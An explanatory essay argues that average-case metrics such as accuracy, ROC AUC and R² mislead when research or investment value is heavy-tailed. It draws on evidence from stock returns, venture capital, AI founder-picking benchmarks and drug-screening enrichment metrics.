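# Why average-case metrics mislead when heavy-tailed research decisions are delegated to AI

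## Heavy-tailed decisions and the usual ways of scoring an AI assistant

Much research work consists of choosing among candidates before anyone knows how they will turn out. A foundation picks grant proposals, a drug company picks compounds to test, a security team picks which software flaws to repair first, and a research group picks its next question. An organisation delegates such a decision when it lets an AI system, today usually a large language model, do part of the choosing. The system may filter out candidates, score them (for instance with a probability of success), rank them for people to work through in order, or choose outright and commit the money or laboratory time. Mistakes in filtering are the hardest to notice because nobody reads the proposals that were removed, whereas a person who doubts a score can still read the proposal.

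People usually score an AI assistant by its average performance over test cases, such as the share of judgments it got right. This average is a good guide when the candidates being judged matter about equally. But in many research decisions, a few candidates carry most of the value. In security, a few carry most of the harm, because attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. A system can do well on the typical candidate while failing on those few.

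### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail when a few extreme items make up a large share of the total. Human height does not have a heavy tail, because the tallest 1% of adults account for little more than 1% of all adults' combined height. Probability theorists use a stricter definition, which requires the chance of exceeding a value x to fall more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. The two standard families of heavy-tailed distribution, the power law and the lognormal, both meet this definition.

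In a power law, the chance that an item is worth more than x is

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest possible value and α, the tail exponent, sets how fast large values become rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is above 1, the top fraction p of items holds a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the total. With α = 3 the top 1% of items hold about 5% of the value, and with α = 1.5 they hold about 22%.

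The mean is finite only if the exponent α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. When α is above 1 but no higher than 2, the average of a growing sample still approaches the true mean, but slowly, because most samples contain too few very large values and an occasional one contains too many. Halving the typical error of the average takes four times as much data when the variance is finite, but about eight times as much when α = 1.5. The sample variance never settles on a finite value, which undermines the usual standard errors and any score built on squared differences.

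A variable is lognormal if its logarithm has a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Lognormal variables arise when many independent factors multiply together. The mean exceeds the median by a factor of e^(σ²/2). All the moments, including the variance, are finite, but value can still be extremely concentrated. With σ = 2, the top 1% of items hold about 37% of the total, more than under a power law with α = 1.5, which has infinite variance.

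The families are hard to tell apart in real data. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that the common least-squares method can badly misestimate the exponent, and that few quantities follow a power law over their whole range. (Their α is the exponent of the density, which is one larger than the tail exponent above.) Citations to scientific articles are an example. Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, fitted three models to articles from 2004 in 20 subject categories and rejected the pure power law, even for the tail. The lognormal and a modified "hooked" power law did better. *Power laws in citation distributions* (2014) reports a plausible power law in 14 fields, usually covering less than 1% of the articles, with exponents between 3.24 and 4.69, which imply a finite variance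 under either convention.

### How concentrated value is in three fields

The most extreme figures come from the stock market. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) calculated the wealth that 29,081 listed American firms created for their shareholders between 1926 and 2025, beyond what Treasury bills would have paid. The net total was $91 trillion, and 46 firms, or 0.16% of them, accounted for half of it. About 59% of the firms left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have. The median stock lost 6.9% over its listed life, while the mean return was 30,621%. In the same calculation for 1926 to 2016, 89 firms accounted for half of the total, so concentration has risen. Worldwide, 2.4% of firms accounted for all of the $75.7 trillion in net wealth created from 1991 to 2020, according to *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, a W. P. Carey School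 of Business summary of Bessembinder's research.

These figures are net of losses, which slightly exaggerates the concentration because the losing firms reduce the total used to calculate the winners' share. Adding back the $10.7 trillion that the losers destroyed lowers the share of the top 46 firms from half of the net total to roughly 45% of gross gains, so wealth creation is still almost as concentrated.

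Firms could reach the top without spectacular years. Altria, the tobacco company with the highest cumulative return in Bessembinder's data, returned 16.5% a year for a century. Vulcan Materials returned 14.0% a year over the same period and ended with about a ninth of Altria's cumulative wealth per dollar invested. Small differences in annual returns compound into a heavy tail, but someone comparing the two firms in any one year would have had little basis for choosing between them.

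Returns on startups have a similar shape over shorter periods. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, estimated what venture capitalists earned on 46,372 startups. The median result was a loss of $0.5 million, the mean was a gain of $26 million, and only 24% of the startups made their investors a profit. Some of that profit exists only on paper, because many of the companies are still private and were valued at about a third less than their latest valuation. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) has less of this problem because it followed an older group, American startups that first raised venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, and the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of all gross returns.

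Citations are more evenly spread, though how evenly depends on whose papers one counts. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (Frahm and Shepelyansky, 2026) examined 15 Nobel laureates and found that, on average, the top 1% of a laureate's papers receive 30% of the citations and the bottom half receive 2.7%. But laureates are a sample chosen for having written famous papers. Among astronomy papers that used one archive of telescope data, the top 10% received half of the citations, according to *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (2025). *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) reports that the top 1% of preprints receive only 5% to 10% of citations, depending on the kind of preprint.

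Citations are not becoming more concentrated everywhere. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) found that concentration has declined since 1980, mainly because fewer articles now go uncited. Citations are also only a proxy for scientific value, which could be more or less concentrated than they are. The case for a heavy tail in research is therefore good, but less direct than in finance, where value is measured in money.

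All these figures describe outcomes after the fact. In *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market*, Morrow (2026) quotes Bessembinder, who distinguishes identifying the great stocks in hindsight from identifying them in advance, which is much harder. Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of 0.1 between the scores that partners at one successful venture capital firm gave startups at the first investment and the eventual returns. The scores of the startups that did extremely well were statistically indistinguishable from those of the rest. The comparison covers only startups that the firm backed, so the partners may have been better at turning down hopeless ones. But investors also turn down hits. A partner at another firm, Bessemer, passed up an early chance to meet Google's founders, and one of the investors who did back Google made 320 times its money.

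Grantmakers have acted on this kind of evidence. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the American funder Open Philanthropy called its approach "hits-based giving". Karnofsky suspected that a small number of enormous successes account for a large share of philanthropy's total impact and make up for many failures. The funder was therefore willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough. This was a conjecture about philanthropy, but the reasoning holds wherever the tail is heavy.

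Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of paying $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. Suppose a test can pick out the one project in ten whose chance of success is 10%. Each project that passes has an expected profit of $890, so the test is worth running at any price below $89 per project tested. Nine in ten of the projects that pass will still fail, so the test has a low hit rate (the share of its picks that succeed) even though it makes funding these projects profitable.

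### The average-case metrics

An average-case metric is a score that gives every test item equal weight. Five of them dominate the evaluation of AI systems that filter, score or rank:

- Accuracy is the number of correct yes-or-no calls divided by the number of calls.
- Mean error is the average gap between the forecast value and the true value. The gap may enter as it stands, ignoring its sign (mean absolute error), or squared (mean squared error).
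- ROC AUC, the area under the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen good item ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- Rank correlation measures how far two orderings of the same items agree, from −1 to 1. The usual version is Spearman's rho. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks.
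- The Brier score is for probability forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better.

Accuracy, ROC AUC and the Brier score don't account for how much each item is worth. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so an item worth a hundred times as much as the next one still ranks just one place above it. Mean error does use the values themselves.

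### A running example

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and can afford 100. Nine hundred of the proposals are worth nothing, 90 are worth 1 unit each, nine are worth 10 each and one is worth 100, for a total of 280 units. The best possible selection takes all 100 proposals that have any value. The top ten, the hits, make up 190 of the 280 units.

Assistant A funds all 90 proposals worth 1 and 10 worthless ones, but none of the hits. Assistant B funds all ten hits, 40 of the proposals worth 1, and 50 worthless ones. Value captured is the total value of the chosen proposals divided by the highest total anyone could have chosen, which here is 280. For the other scores, a decision to fund counts as a forecast that the proposal is worth 1, with probability 1, and a rejection counts as a forecast that it is worth nothing.

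| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 90% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| ROC AUC | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Value captured | 32% | 82% |

Assistant A scores better than B on every row but the last. B makes 100 mistakes, funding 50 worthless proposals and rejecting 50 worth 1 unit each, while A makes only 20. But ten of A's mistakes lose 190 units of value in total, while all of B's lose 50. This shortfall from the best available decision is called regret. Rejecting all 1,000 proposals would match B's 90% accuracy but capture no value.

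Squaring the errors does put B ahead, with a score of 10.6 to A's 10.9. The margin is small because over 90% of each assistant's squared error comes from the one proposal worth 100, which A forecast at 0 and B at 1. These two forecasts are almost equally inaccurate, but the decisions they lead to differ in value by 100 units.

Expected value is an average, with each outcome weighted by its probability, and Karnofsky's case for accepting likely failures rests on it. A funder who can make 100 grants and wants the largest total value should choose the assistant with the highest mean value per grant, which is B, by 2.3 units to 0.9. The fault may therefore lie in accuracy, which counts every correct call equally, rather than in averaging. A funder who averaged value instead would have chosen the right assistant without any theory of tails.

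This objection is correct for the example as it stands. But average value is hard to measure when the tail is heavy, because it depends on very few items. If B had also missed the proposal worth 100 and funded another worthless one in its place, its value captured would have fallen from 82% to 46%, and its accuracy from 90% to 89.8%. A funder who tested both assistants on 100 proposals drawn at random from the 1,000 would have a nine in ten chance of leaving that proposal out of the test. And if value followed a power law with α at or below 1, there would be no finite expected value to estimate. Accuracy stays steady on small samples, which is convenient and probably part of why people rely on it, but it is steady because it gives the proposal worth 100 the same weight as any other.

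## How often it is right against how much it gets right: evidence from finance

### Accuracy weighted by value

Assistant A in the example above makes the right call on 98% of the proposals and captures 32% of the value. A short identity accounts for the whole gap. Let c be 1 for an item that the assistant calls correctly and 0 for an item it gets wrong, and let v be the item's value. Ordinary accuracy is the mean of c. Value-weighted accuracy counts each call in proportion to the value at stake:

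value-weighted accuracy = Σcv / Σv = mean(cv) / mean(v).

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means, so mean(cv) = mean(c) × mean(v) + Cov(c, v). Dividing by mean(v) gives

value-weighted accuracy = accuracy + Cov(c, v) / mean(v).

The covariance is negative when the assistant tends to be wrong on the valuable items, and zero when its mistakes are unrelated to value.

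For Assistant A, mean(v) is 280 / 1,000 = 0.28. Among the valuable proposals, it correctly judges only the 90 worth 1 unit each, so mean(cv) is 0.09. The covariance is 0.09 − 0.98 × 0.28 = −0.184. Dividing this by mean(v) gives a correction of −0.66, which lowers A's accuracy from 0.98 to a value-weighted 0.32. For Assistant B, the correction is only −0.08, which lowers its accuracy from 0.90 to 0.82. The proposals A misjudged were worth 9.5 units on average, 34 times the average for the whole pool. If its 20 mistakes had fallen at random, its expected value-weighted accuracy would have been 98%.

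Value-weighted accuracy equals value captured here because the budget covers every proposal that has any value. The two measures differ when the budget is too small to do that. Value-weighted accuracy also gives worthless proposals no weight, so an assistant could reach 100% by approving everything.

Writing the covariance in terms of a correlation brings out the part that the tail plays:

Cov(c, v) / mean(v) = r × √(a(1 − a)) × SD(v) / mean(v),

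where a is the accuracy, r is the correlation between being right and being valuable, and SD is the standard deviation. For Assistant A the three factors are −0.40, 0.14 and 11.8. If the proposals' values had a standard deviation of only a tenth of their mean, the same accuracy and the same correlation would have cost about half a percentage point instead of 66. A heavy tail does no damage to an assistant whose errors are unrelated to value, but it greatly magnifies even a moderate tendency to fail on the valuable items.

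Finance is a good place to check whether real forecasters have that tendency, because the value of each call is recorded in money.

### Forecast errors and trading profits

Suppose a trader buys one contract whenever a forecast points up and sells one whenever it points down. Each correct call earns the size of the price move, and each wrong call loses it. Before trading costs, the profit is (2w − 1) times the sum of the absolute price moves, where w is accuracy weighted by the size of the move. A forecaster can therefore be right most of the time and still lose money. For example, if prices move by 1 point on 240 days and by 30 points on ten days, someone who is right on 200 of the quiet days but wrong on the other 40 and on all ten days with large moves is right 80% of the time and loses 140 points.

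Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why companies pay for professional forecasts when the usual error statistics, such as mean absolute error, often show them to be about as accurate as a naive model's. They measured forecasts by the profit each would have produced and found only a very weak relationship between profit and the error statistics. The forecasts were of US Treasury bill rates, according to Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*. The correlation between profit and root mean squared error was not significant and often had the wrong sign, with larger errors accompanying larger profits.

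One simple statistic, directional accuracy, did track profit. It is the share of forecasts that correctly predict a rise or a fall. *Professional economic forecasts* applied it to forecasts of gross national product. The professionals clearly beat the cheap alternatives on directional accuracy, which had no systematic relationship with the conventional error measures.

This result is a reason not to reject all average-case metrics. Directional accuracy is one of them, since it gives a call on a quiet day the same weight as a call on the day of a crash. But if a forecaster's mistakes are unrelated to the size of the move, the covariance in the identity is zero and profit follows accuracy.

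Dorfman and McIntosh simulated this case. They took daily prices of corn and soybean futures and generated artificial forecasts that were right on a chosen percentage of days, with those days picked at random. They ran 5,000 simulated years at each level of accuracy. For soybeans in 1988, and a trader with little aversion to risk, forecasts that were right 60% of the time were worth about $19,000 a year on a single contract. At 80% the figure was $69,000, and at 100% it was $120,000. But the simulation assumes that errors fall at random. Dorfman and McIntosh point out that, because volatility changes over time, when a system is right can matter more for profit than how often it is right. The directional score doesn't measure whether the errors fall on quiet days or volatile ones.

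### Yes-or-no forecasts and open-ended payoffs

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, tells of a trader whose manager asks whether the market will go up or down. The trader answers "up", and the manager is furious to learn that the trader has bet on a fall. The answer and the bet are consistent if the possible fall is large enough to outweigh its lower probability. For example, if the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, its expected change is −2.3%. Someone who bets on a fall every time will be wrong on about seven bets in ten but will make money on average.

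Taleb generalises the story by comparing two quantities. Take a high threshold K and an uncertain outcome X. The first quantity is the expected payoff from outcomes above K, which depends on how far above K they land. The second is K multiplied by the probability of exceeding it, as if every success were worth exactly K. For a power law with tail exponent α, the first divided by the second approaches

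α / (α − 1).

With α = 3 the ratio is 1.5, and with α = 1.5 it is 3. With α = 1.16, which corresponds to the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the land, it is above 7. Under a normal distribution, the ratio shrinks towards 1 as the threshold rises. It is about 1.14 when outcomes exceed the threshold 1% of the time, and 1.06 when they exceed it once in 10,000 times. Someone who knows the probability of a large outcome therefore knows nearly everything about its expected payoff if the tails are thin, but can miss most of the payoff if they are heavy.

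The chance of success and the payoff from success can even move in opposite directions. If a project's value is lognormal with a fixed mean, raising σ, the standard deviation of its logarithm, makes the project less likely to beat that mean but increases the share of its expected value that comes from outcomes above it. At σ = 1, the chance is 31% and the share is 69%. At σ = 4, the chance is 2% and the share is 98%. An assistant that ranks projects by their chance of beating that mean would put the second project far below the first, although both have the same expected value. Taleb notes that venture capital typically follows this pattern, since riskier projects are less likely to succeed but pay more when they do.

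Accuracy is also the steadier measure, as it was in the funding example. If each of n independent forecasts has probability p of being right, the share that are right has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), however heavy the tail of the underlying outcome. At 90% accuracy, that is less than one percentage point after 1,000 forecasts. The Brier score also settles quickly, because each of its terms lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster may therefore have a solid record for accuracy long before anyone can tell whether following the forecasts makes money.

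Taleb goes further and argues that under some distributions a good record on yes-or-no forecasts is likely to be a sign of bad performance. He supports this with mathematics and with cases such as Morgan Stanley's. In 2007 the bank correctly expected property prices to fall, but it took positions that would gain from a mild decline and lose heavily in a severe one. Such cases show that a forecaster can be accurate and still lose money, but not how often this happens, and in Leitch and Tanner's Treasury bill forecasts accuracy and profit went together. Taleb also accepts that yes-or-no scoring suits payoffs that are themselves yes-or-no, such as those that depend on who wins an election.

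### A negative R² and a profitable strategy

R² is the usual score for forecasts of stock returns. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's total squared error to that of a simple benchmark, such as always forecasting zero. A negative R² means the forecasts were less accurate than the benchmark. Investors care more about the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

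Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that a strategy can earn a substantial Sharpe ratio even when its R² is negative. Much of the reason is that R² penalizes forecasts that are too large, which need not affect the Sharpe ratio. Suppose next month's expected return is equally likely to be +0.5% or −0.5%, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.5%. A model that forecasts the expected return perfectly has an R² of only 1.2%. A second model that always gets the sign of the expected return right but forecasts ±2.5%, five times too much, has an R² of −18%. If a trader holds positions proportional to the forecasts, the second model's positions are five times as large. This multiplies both the average profit and its standard deviation by five, so both models have the same annualized Sharpe ratio of about 0.38.

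This failure of R², which is unrelated to heavy tails, arises because squared error depends on the size of the forecasts as well as their correlation with outcomes, and a trader can correct the size by betting less.

Kelly and colleagues tested the idea on the US stock market from 1926 to 2020. They expanded 15 standard predictors into models, some with 10,000 or more parameters, and trained some of the models on only 12 months of data. Most of the models had a substantially negative R². Even so, using the forecasts to decide how much stock to hold raised the annualized Sharpe ratio by about 0.47 over holding the market. The strategies also cut holdings ahead of 14 of the 15 recessions in the test period.

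Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, cast doubt on where that profit came from. The paper showed that with such short training windows, the forecast reduces to an average of recent returns that gives the most recent ones the most weight. The model therefore follows a momentum strategy, buying after rises, and it trades less when the predictors are volatile. This strategy happened to do well over the historical period. When Nagel fed the method artificial data in which returns tend to reverse, it built the same momentum strategy and did badly.

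Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, found that the complex models did not beat a forecast equal to the average past return. The original models had no intercept, and their predictors were not centred on zero, so the forecasts partly tracked that average. Once Guo and colleagues centred the predictors, the models could no longer time the market. Models trained on the real predictors did not significantly outperform models trained on randomly resampled ones.

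The original position still has defenders, including Kelly and Malamud (2025), who extended the analysis in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) supports their view that returns depend on the standard predictors in a highly complex way. It estimates that the true predictability of market returns is 10 to 20 times the R² that models typically achieve on new data. If so, a low R² partly reflects how little data there is to learn from.

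The critics have the stronger argument about this strategy, since a real signal should survive a change as mild as centring the predictors. Their criticism does not affect the algebra connecting R² and profit. But it is also a reason not to treat profit as the obvious replacement for R², because the US stock market has only one history, and a strategy can profit from it without having learned anything from its predictors.

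### Venture capitalists who adopted data tools

Choosing startups resembles choosing research projects more than trading Treasury bills does, because each candidate is new, the outcome takes years, and the returns have a heavy tail. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) studied how venture capital firms changed their investments after adopting machine learning and similar tools.

Dozens of firms have built platforms that automatically track startups and score them using patterns in the records of earlier ones, Bonelli explains in HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*. Researchers in this area, including Bonelli, have used job postings to determine when a firm adopted such a platform, according to Crumling (2024) in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*. Bonelli also measured how closely each startup resembled earlier ones by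 comparing the text of its business description with those of startups in the same industry that venture capitalists had already funded.

Firms that adopted the tools became better at picking startups that survived and raised further money, but only among startups similar to past ones. They also moved their portfolios towards such startups and became less likely to fund breakthroughs, which Bonelli defines as startups that go public or obtain highly cited patents. In terms of the identity, accuracy on the common outcome rose while the errors shifted towards the most valuable cases.

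Mazet Sonilhac gives the likely explanation in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*. The algorithms learn from past companies, so they may do poorly on startups that differ radically from any in the data. Historical records contain many ordinary survivals and failures but very few exceptional successes, and those few may have little in common with the next one.

Firms that buy data tools might already have been moving towards safer investments, in which case the tools would not have caused the change. To address this, Bonelli used the launch of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. It made software and web companies cheaper to start, so investors in certain industries suddenly had many more startups to evaluate. Screening by hand became more work, which gave these investors a reason to automate that was unrelated to any preference for safer investments.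 The shift away from breakthroughs appears in this comparison too.

This is reasonable evidence of a causal effect, though cheap computing power may also have changed the startups themselves. If it led to a wave of similar web companies, investors in those industries would have ended up with more familiar portfolios whatever tools they used. Bonelli is suitably cautious, describing the variation as "plausibly exogenous" and the results as suggesting causality.

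A tool that reduces both failures and breakthroughs could produce a net gain or a net loss, depending on the size of each change. Among the startups that Kerr and colleagues followed, 6% produced about half of gross returns. If a tool lowered the share of such winners in a portfolio from 6% to 5% without changing their average return, gross returns would fall by about 8%. The rest of the portfolio would have to return a sixth more to offset that loss.

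Crumling's research offers more favourable evidence. It covers 927 American venture capital firms from 2010 to 2022 and counts a firm as data-driven from the date it first hired a data specialist. After that date, firms made 15% more investments a year (about half an investment per firm) outside California, Massachusetts and New York, where the industry is concentrated. The investments outside the hubs were more likely to fail than the same firms' investments inside them, but also more likely to go public or reach a valuation of $1 billion.

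In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, of a later version of the paper, Crumling widens the comparison to startups outside a firm's usual region or industry. Data-driven firms made about 20% more of these investments a year. Their total number of investments did not grow more than that of firms that had hired a new general partner, so the result does not simply reflect growing firms investing more everywhere. Among startups that survived the early funding rounds, those outside a firm's network were more likely to become major successes. This finding covers only survivors, and a group can have excellent survivors and still lose money overall.

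Both sets of findings can be right, because Bonelli measures whether a startup's business is new, whereas Crumling measures whether the startup lies outside the investor's network. For example, a scoring tool could lead a Californian firm to a conventional software company in Ohio that none of its partners would have heard of. But Crumling finds more rare successes among some of the investments made with data tools, so firms that use these tools do not inevitably miss breakthroughs. The result may depend on whether a firm uses the tool to find candidates or to reject them.

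Human investors are also a weak standard to beat. Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* describes an algorithm that Davenport, a finance researcher, trained on information available when startups went through incubator and accelerator programmes. Its predictions suggested that venture capitalists had spent millions of dollars on companies they should have known would fail. However, Davenport counted a startup as successful if it went public, merged, was bought, or merely raised a third or later major funding round. An algorithm that does well by this definition is good at avoiding failures, and Bonelli found the same strength in firms that went on to miss breakthroughs.

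For *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital*, Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people at firms that make heavy use of AI. People still make the final investment decisions at these firms, but software selects which startups they see. One firm's system cuts about 1,000 leads a week to a few dozen, and another firm estimates that only 5% to 7% of teams get a partner's direct attention. Some firms deliberately let more weak candidates through so that the software does not screen out unusual founders.

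### Language models that pick founders

Researchers have begun to test language models on the same task. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) gave nine models profiles of startup founders and asked which founders would succeed. Their main measures are precision, the field's name for the hit rate, and a combined score, F0.5. Their baseline, the precision of investing in the whole market, is 1.9%. The startup programme Y Combinator achieved 1.7 times that precision, and leading venture capital firms achieved 2.9 times. DeepSeek-V3 reached more than six times the baseline, and most of the models beat the human benchmarks.

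The F0.5 score combines precision P with recall R, the share of all successful founders that the model picks:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R).

The F0.5 score gives precision more weight than recall. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a more recent model but no longer a leading one, had a precision of 59.0% and an F0.5 of 16.2% on the benchmark's 4,500 profiles. These figures imply a recall of about 4%, so GPT-5 was right about most of the founders it picked but missed about 96% of those who went on to succeed.

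Precision also depends on how common success is in the test. *Policy Induction* (2025), which likewise uses F0.5 as its main score, tested models on 100 successful founders and 1,000 failed ones, so picking at random would give a precision of 9%. A model that had 50% precision on this test would have about 16% in a market where 1.9% of founders succeed, assuming it told the two groups apart equally well.

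A fund that backs 20 companies a year doesn't need to find every future success, so a short list with high precision would be ideal if all successes paid the same. But these tests only label success as yes or no, so a founder whose company barely qualifies counts as much as the founder of the next Google. GPT-5's low recall would matter little to a small fund if the 4% of successes it found were typical in value. It would be a much worse investor, with the same scores, if it had found the founders with the most conventional records and missed the largest companies. Adding each company's eventual value to the data would allow a direct check, although with 100 successes in the test set, the result would probably depend on two or three of them.

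## Ranking measures that ignore the top of the list: evidence from drug screening

Like a small venture fund, a drug company that uses virtual screening only needs the top of its list to be good. A computer model scores every compound in a library by how likely it is to bind to a protein involved in a disease, and a laboratory tests the compounds with the highest scores. Deep Origin (2026), a drug discovery company, announced a screen of 80 billion virtual compounds, while a laboratory typically tests a few hundred. The compounds that do bind, which chemists call "actives", are the hits.

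The order of the compounds that nobody will test has no effect on what the laboratory finds, but it largely determines ROC AUC.

### Why ROC AUC misleads

Suppose n of the N compounds in a library are active, and let r̄ be the actives' average rank, with rank 1 at the top of the list. Then, if there are no ties,

AUC = 1 − (r̄ − (n + 1)/2) / (N − n).

AUC depends only on the average rank of the actives. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 compounds, ten of them active, and puts five actives in the first five places and the other five in the last five. The actives' average rank is 500.5, so the AUC is 0.5, the same as a random order would give on average. But a laboratory that tested the model's first ten compounds would find five actives, compared with an average of 0.1 if it picked ten at random.

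AUC is also the share of actives found, averaged over every possible false positive rate. When actives are rare, this is almost the same as averaging over every possible number of compounds tested, from none to the whole library. A laboratory that tests 500 compounds out of a million uses only the first 0.05% of that range.

Chemists use the term "early recognition problem" for the task of ranking active compounds near the top of the list. In *Evaluating Virtual Screening Methods*, Truchon and Bayly (2007) derived formulas connecting AUC with the average rank and with the area under the accumulation curve, which plots active compounds found against compounds tested. They concluded that all three are poor metrics for early recognition, for the same reasons.

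### Enrichment factor, RIE and BEDROC

A top-weighted metric counts mainly what stands near the top of the list. The simplest is the enrichment factor (EF). If a laboratory tests the first m compounds and h of them are active,

EF = (h / m) / (n / N).

The enrichment factor (EF) is the hit rate among the tested compounds divided by the hit rate of random picking. An EF of 10 at 1% means the first 1% of the list contains ten times as many actives as a random 1% would.

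The enrichment factor has a sharp cutoff. Robust initial enhancement (RIE) replaces it with a weight that falls smoothly down the list. A compound at rank r gets the weight e^(−αr/N), and

RIE = (average weight of the actives) / (average weight of all compounds).

The denominator of RIE equals (1/N) × (1 − e^(−α)) / (e^(α/N) − 1), so a random order has an expected RIE of 1. Such weights came into use as libraries grew and finding actives late became costly, according to *Regression Enrichment Surfaces* (2020).

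The largest and smallest possible values of RIE depend on the share of actives, R = n/N:

RIE_max = (1 − e^(−αR)) / (R(1 − e^(−α)))

RIE_min = (1 − e^(αR)) / (R(1 − e^α)).

Truchon and Bayly introduced BEDROC, short for Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC, which rescales RIE to run from 0 to 1:

BEDROC = (RIE − RIE_min) / (RIE_max − RIE_min).

The parameter α sets how steeply the weight falls. The first fraction z of the list holds (1 − e^(−αz)) / (1 − e^(−α)) of the total weight. With α = 20, the first 8% of places hold 80% of the weight. *An accurate nucleic acid-small molecule docking framework via geometric deep learning* (2026) uses α = 80.5, which puts 80% of the weight in the first 2%. As α approaches zero, BEDROC becomes more like AUC.

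### Two models in opposite orders

Suppose two models rank the same 1,000 compounds, ten of them active. Model P puts the actives at every tenth rank from 60 to 150. Model Q puts five actives in the first five places and the other five at ranks 500, 600, 700, 800 and 900.

| Measure | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Actives in the first 10 places | 0 | 5 |
| EF at 1% | 0 | 50 |
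| EF at 15% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| RIE (α = 20) | 2.9 | 9.5 |
| BEDROC (α = 20) | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| BEDROC (α = 80.5) | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Model P has a much higher AUC than Q, but a laboratory that can run only ten tests would find no actives with it. Q finds more actives with any number of tests below 100, and P finds more with 110 or more. Choosing by AUC therefore gives the right model for a laboratory that can test 15% of its library, but few virtual screens come close to testing that much.

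Rankings of real models can reverse in the same way. *Predictiveness curves in virtual screening* (2015) compared docking programs, which estimate how well a compound fits a protein's binding site, on the receptor RXR. Surflex-dock had a higher AUC than ICM (0.91 vs. 0.81), but ICM had a higher enrichment factor in the first 2% of the list (24 vs. 17).

### Early recognition against statistical power

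One advantage of AUC is that it uses every active. Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009), in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening*, tested how reliably each metric distinguishes useful models from random ones. They generated up to a million random rankings to find the score on each metric that random rankings exceed 5% of the time. Then they simulated models of varying quality and counted how often their scores passed that threshold. AUC detected useful models most often and BEDROC, with α = 20, least often. They call this a "seesaw effect", in which putting more weight on the first few places means that fewer actives influence the metric and chance can more easily produce a good score.

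How clearly models P and Q beat chance depends on the metric. P's AUC is more than four standard deviations above the average for random rankings, so P is clearly better than chance. But its BEDROC of 0.16 is at Zhao and colleagues' 5% threshold for ten actives, so on that metric P might be a random ranking. Q's BEDROC of 0.52 is far above 0.354, the highest value in their million random rankings, but its AUC is only 1.6 standard deviations above the random average.

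The way Zhao and colleagues simulated good models almost guaranteed that AUC would win. They drew the actives' positions from an exponential distribution, so a better model moved all the actives towards the top together. For positions drawn this way, the average contains all the information about the model's quality, and AUC is a function of that average. A model that works for one chemical family and fails on another would look more like Q, and AUC would be a poor way to detect it.

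As a compromise, Zhao and colleagues propose adding up the logarithms of the actives' ranks. Moving an active from rank 10 to rank 1 then counts as much as moving it from 1,000 to 100. This sum had more statistical power than BEDROC in the simulations, though less than AUC. Small tests are still noisy. In one example with ten actives among 749 compounds, one method ranked six actives in the top 16, while the other method's best active was 22nd. The p-value for the difference was 0.039, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

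### Faults of the top-weighted metrics

The enrichment factor can't exceed N/n, the total number of compounds divided by the number of actives. Brocidiacono, Popov and Tropsha (2024), in *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening*, point out that this limit is low in practice. The widely used benchmark DUD-E averages 61 decoys (compounds presumed inactive) per active, so no model can score above about 62 on a typical target. Laboratory robots can test hundreds of thousands of random compounds. To find as many actives with only a few hundred tests, a virtual screen needs an enrichment of around 1,000. DUD-E scores can't distinguish a model that achieves this from one that falls far short.

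BEDROC also depends on the share of actives, although it always runs from 0 to 1. In a list of 1,000 compounds, a random ranking has an expected BEDROC (at α = 20) of about 0.05 if 10 are active and 0.12 if 100 are active. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores from different compound lists.

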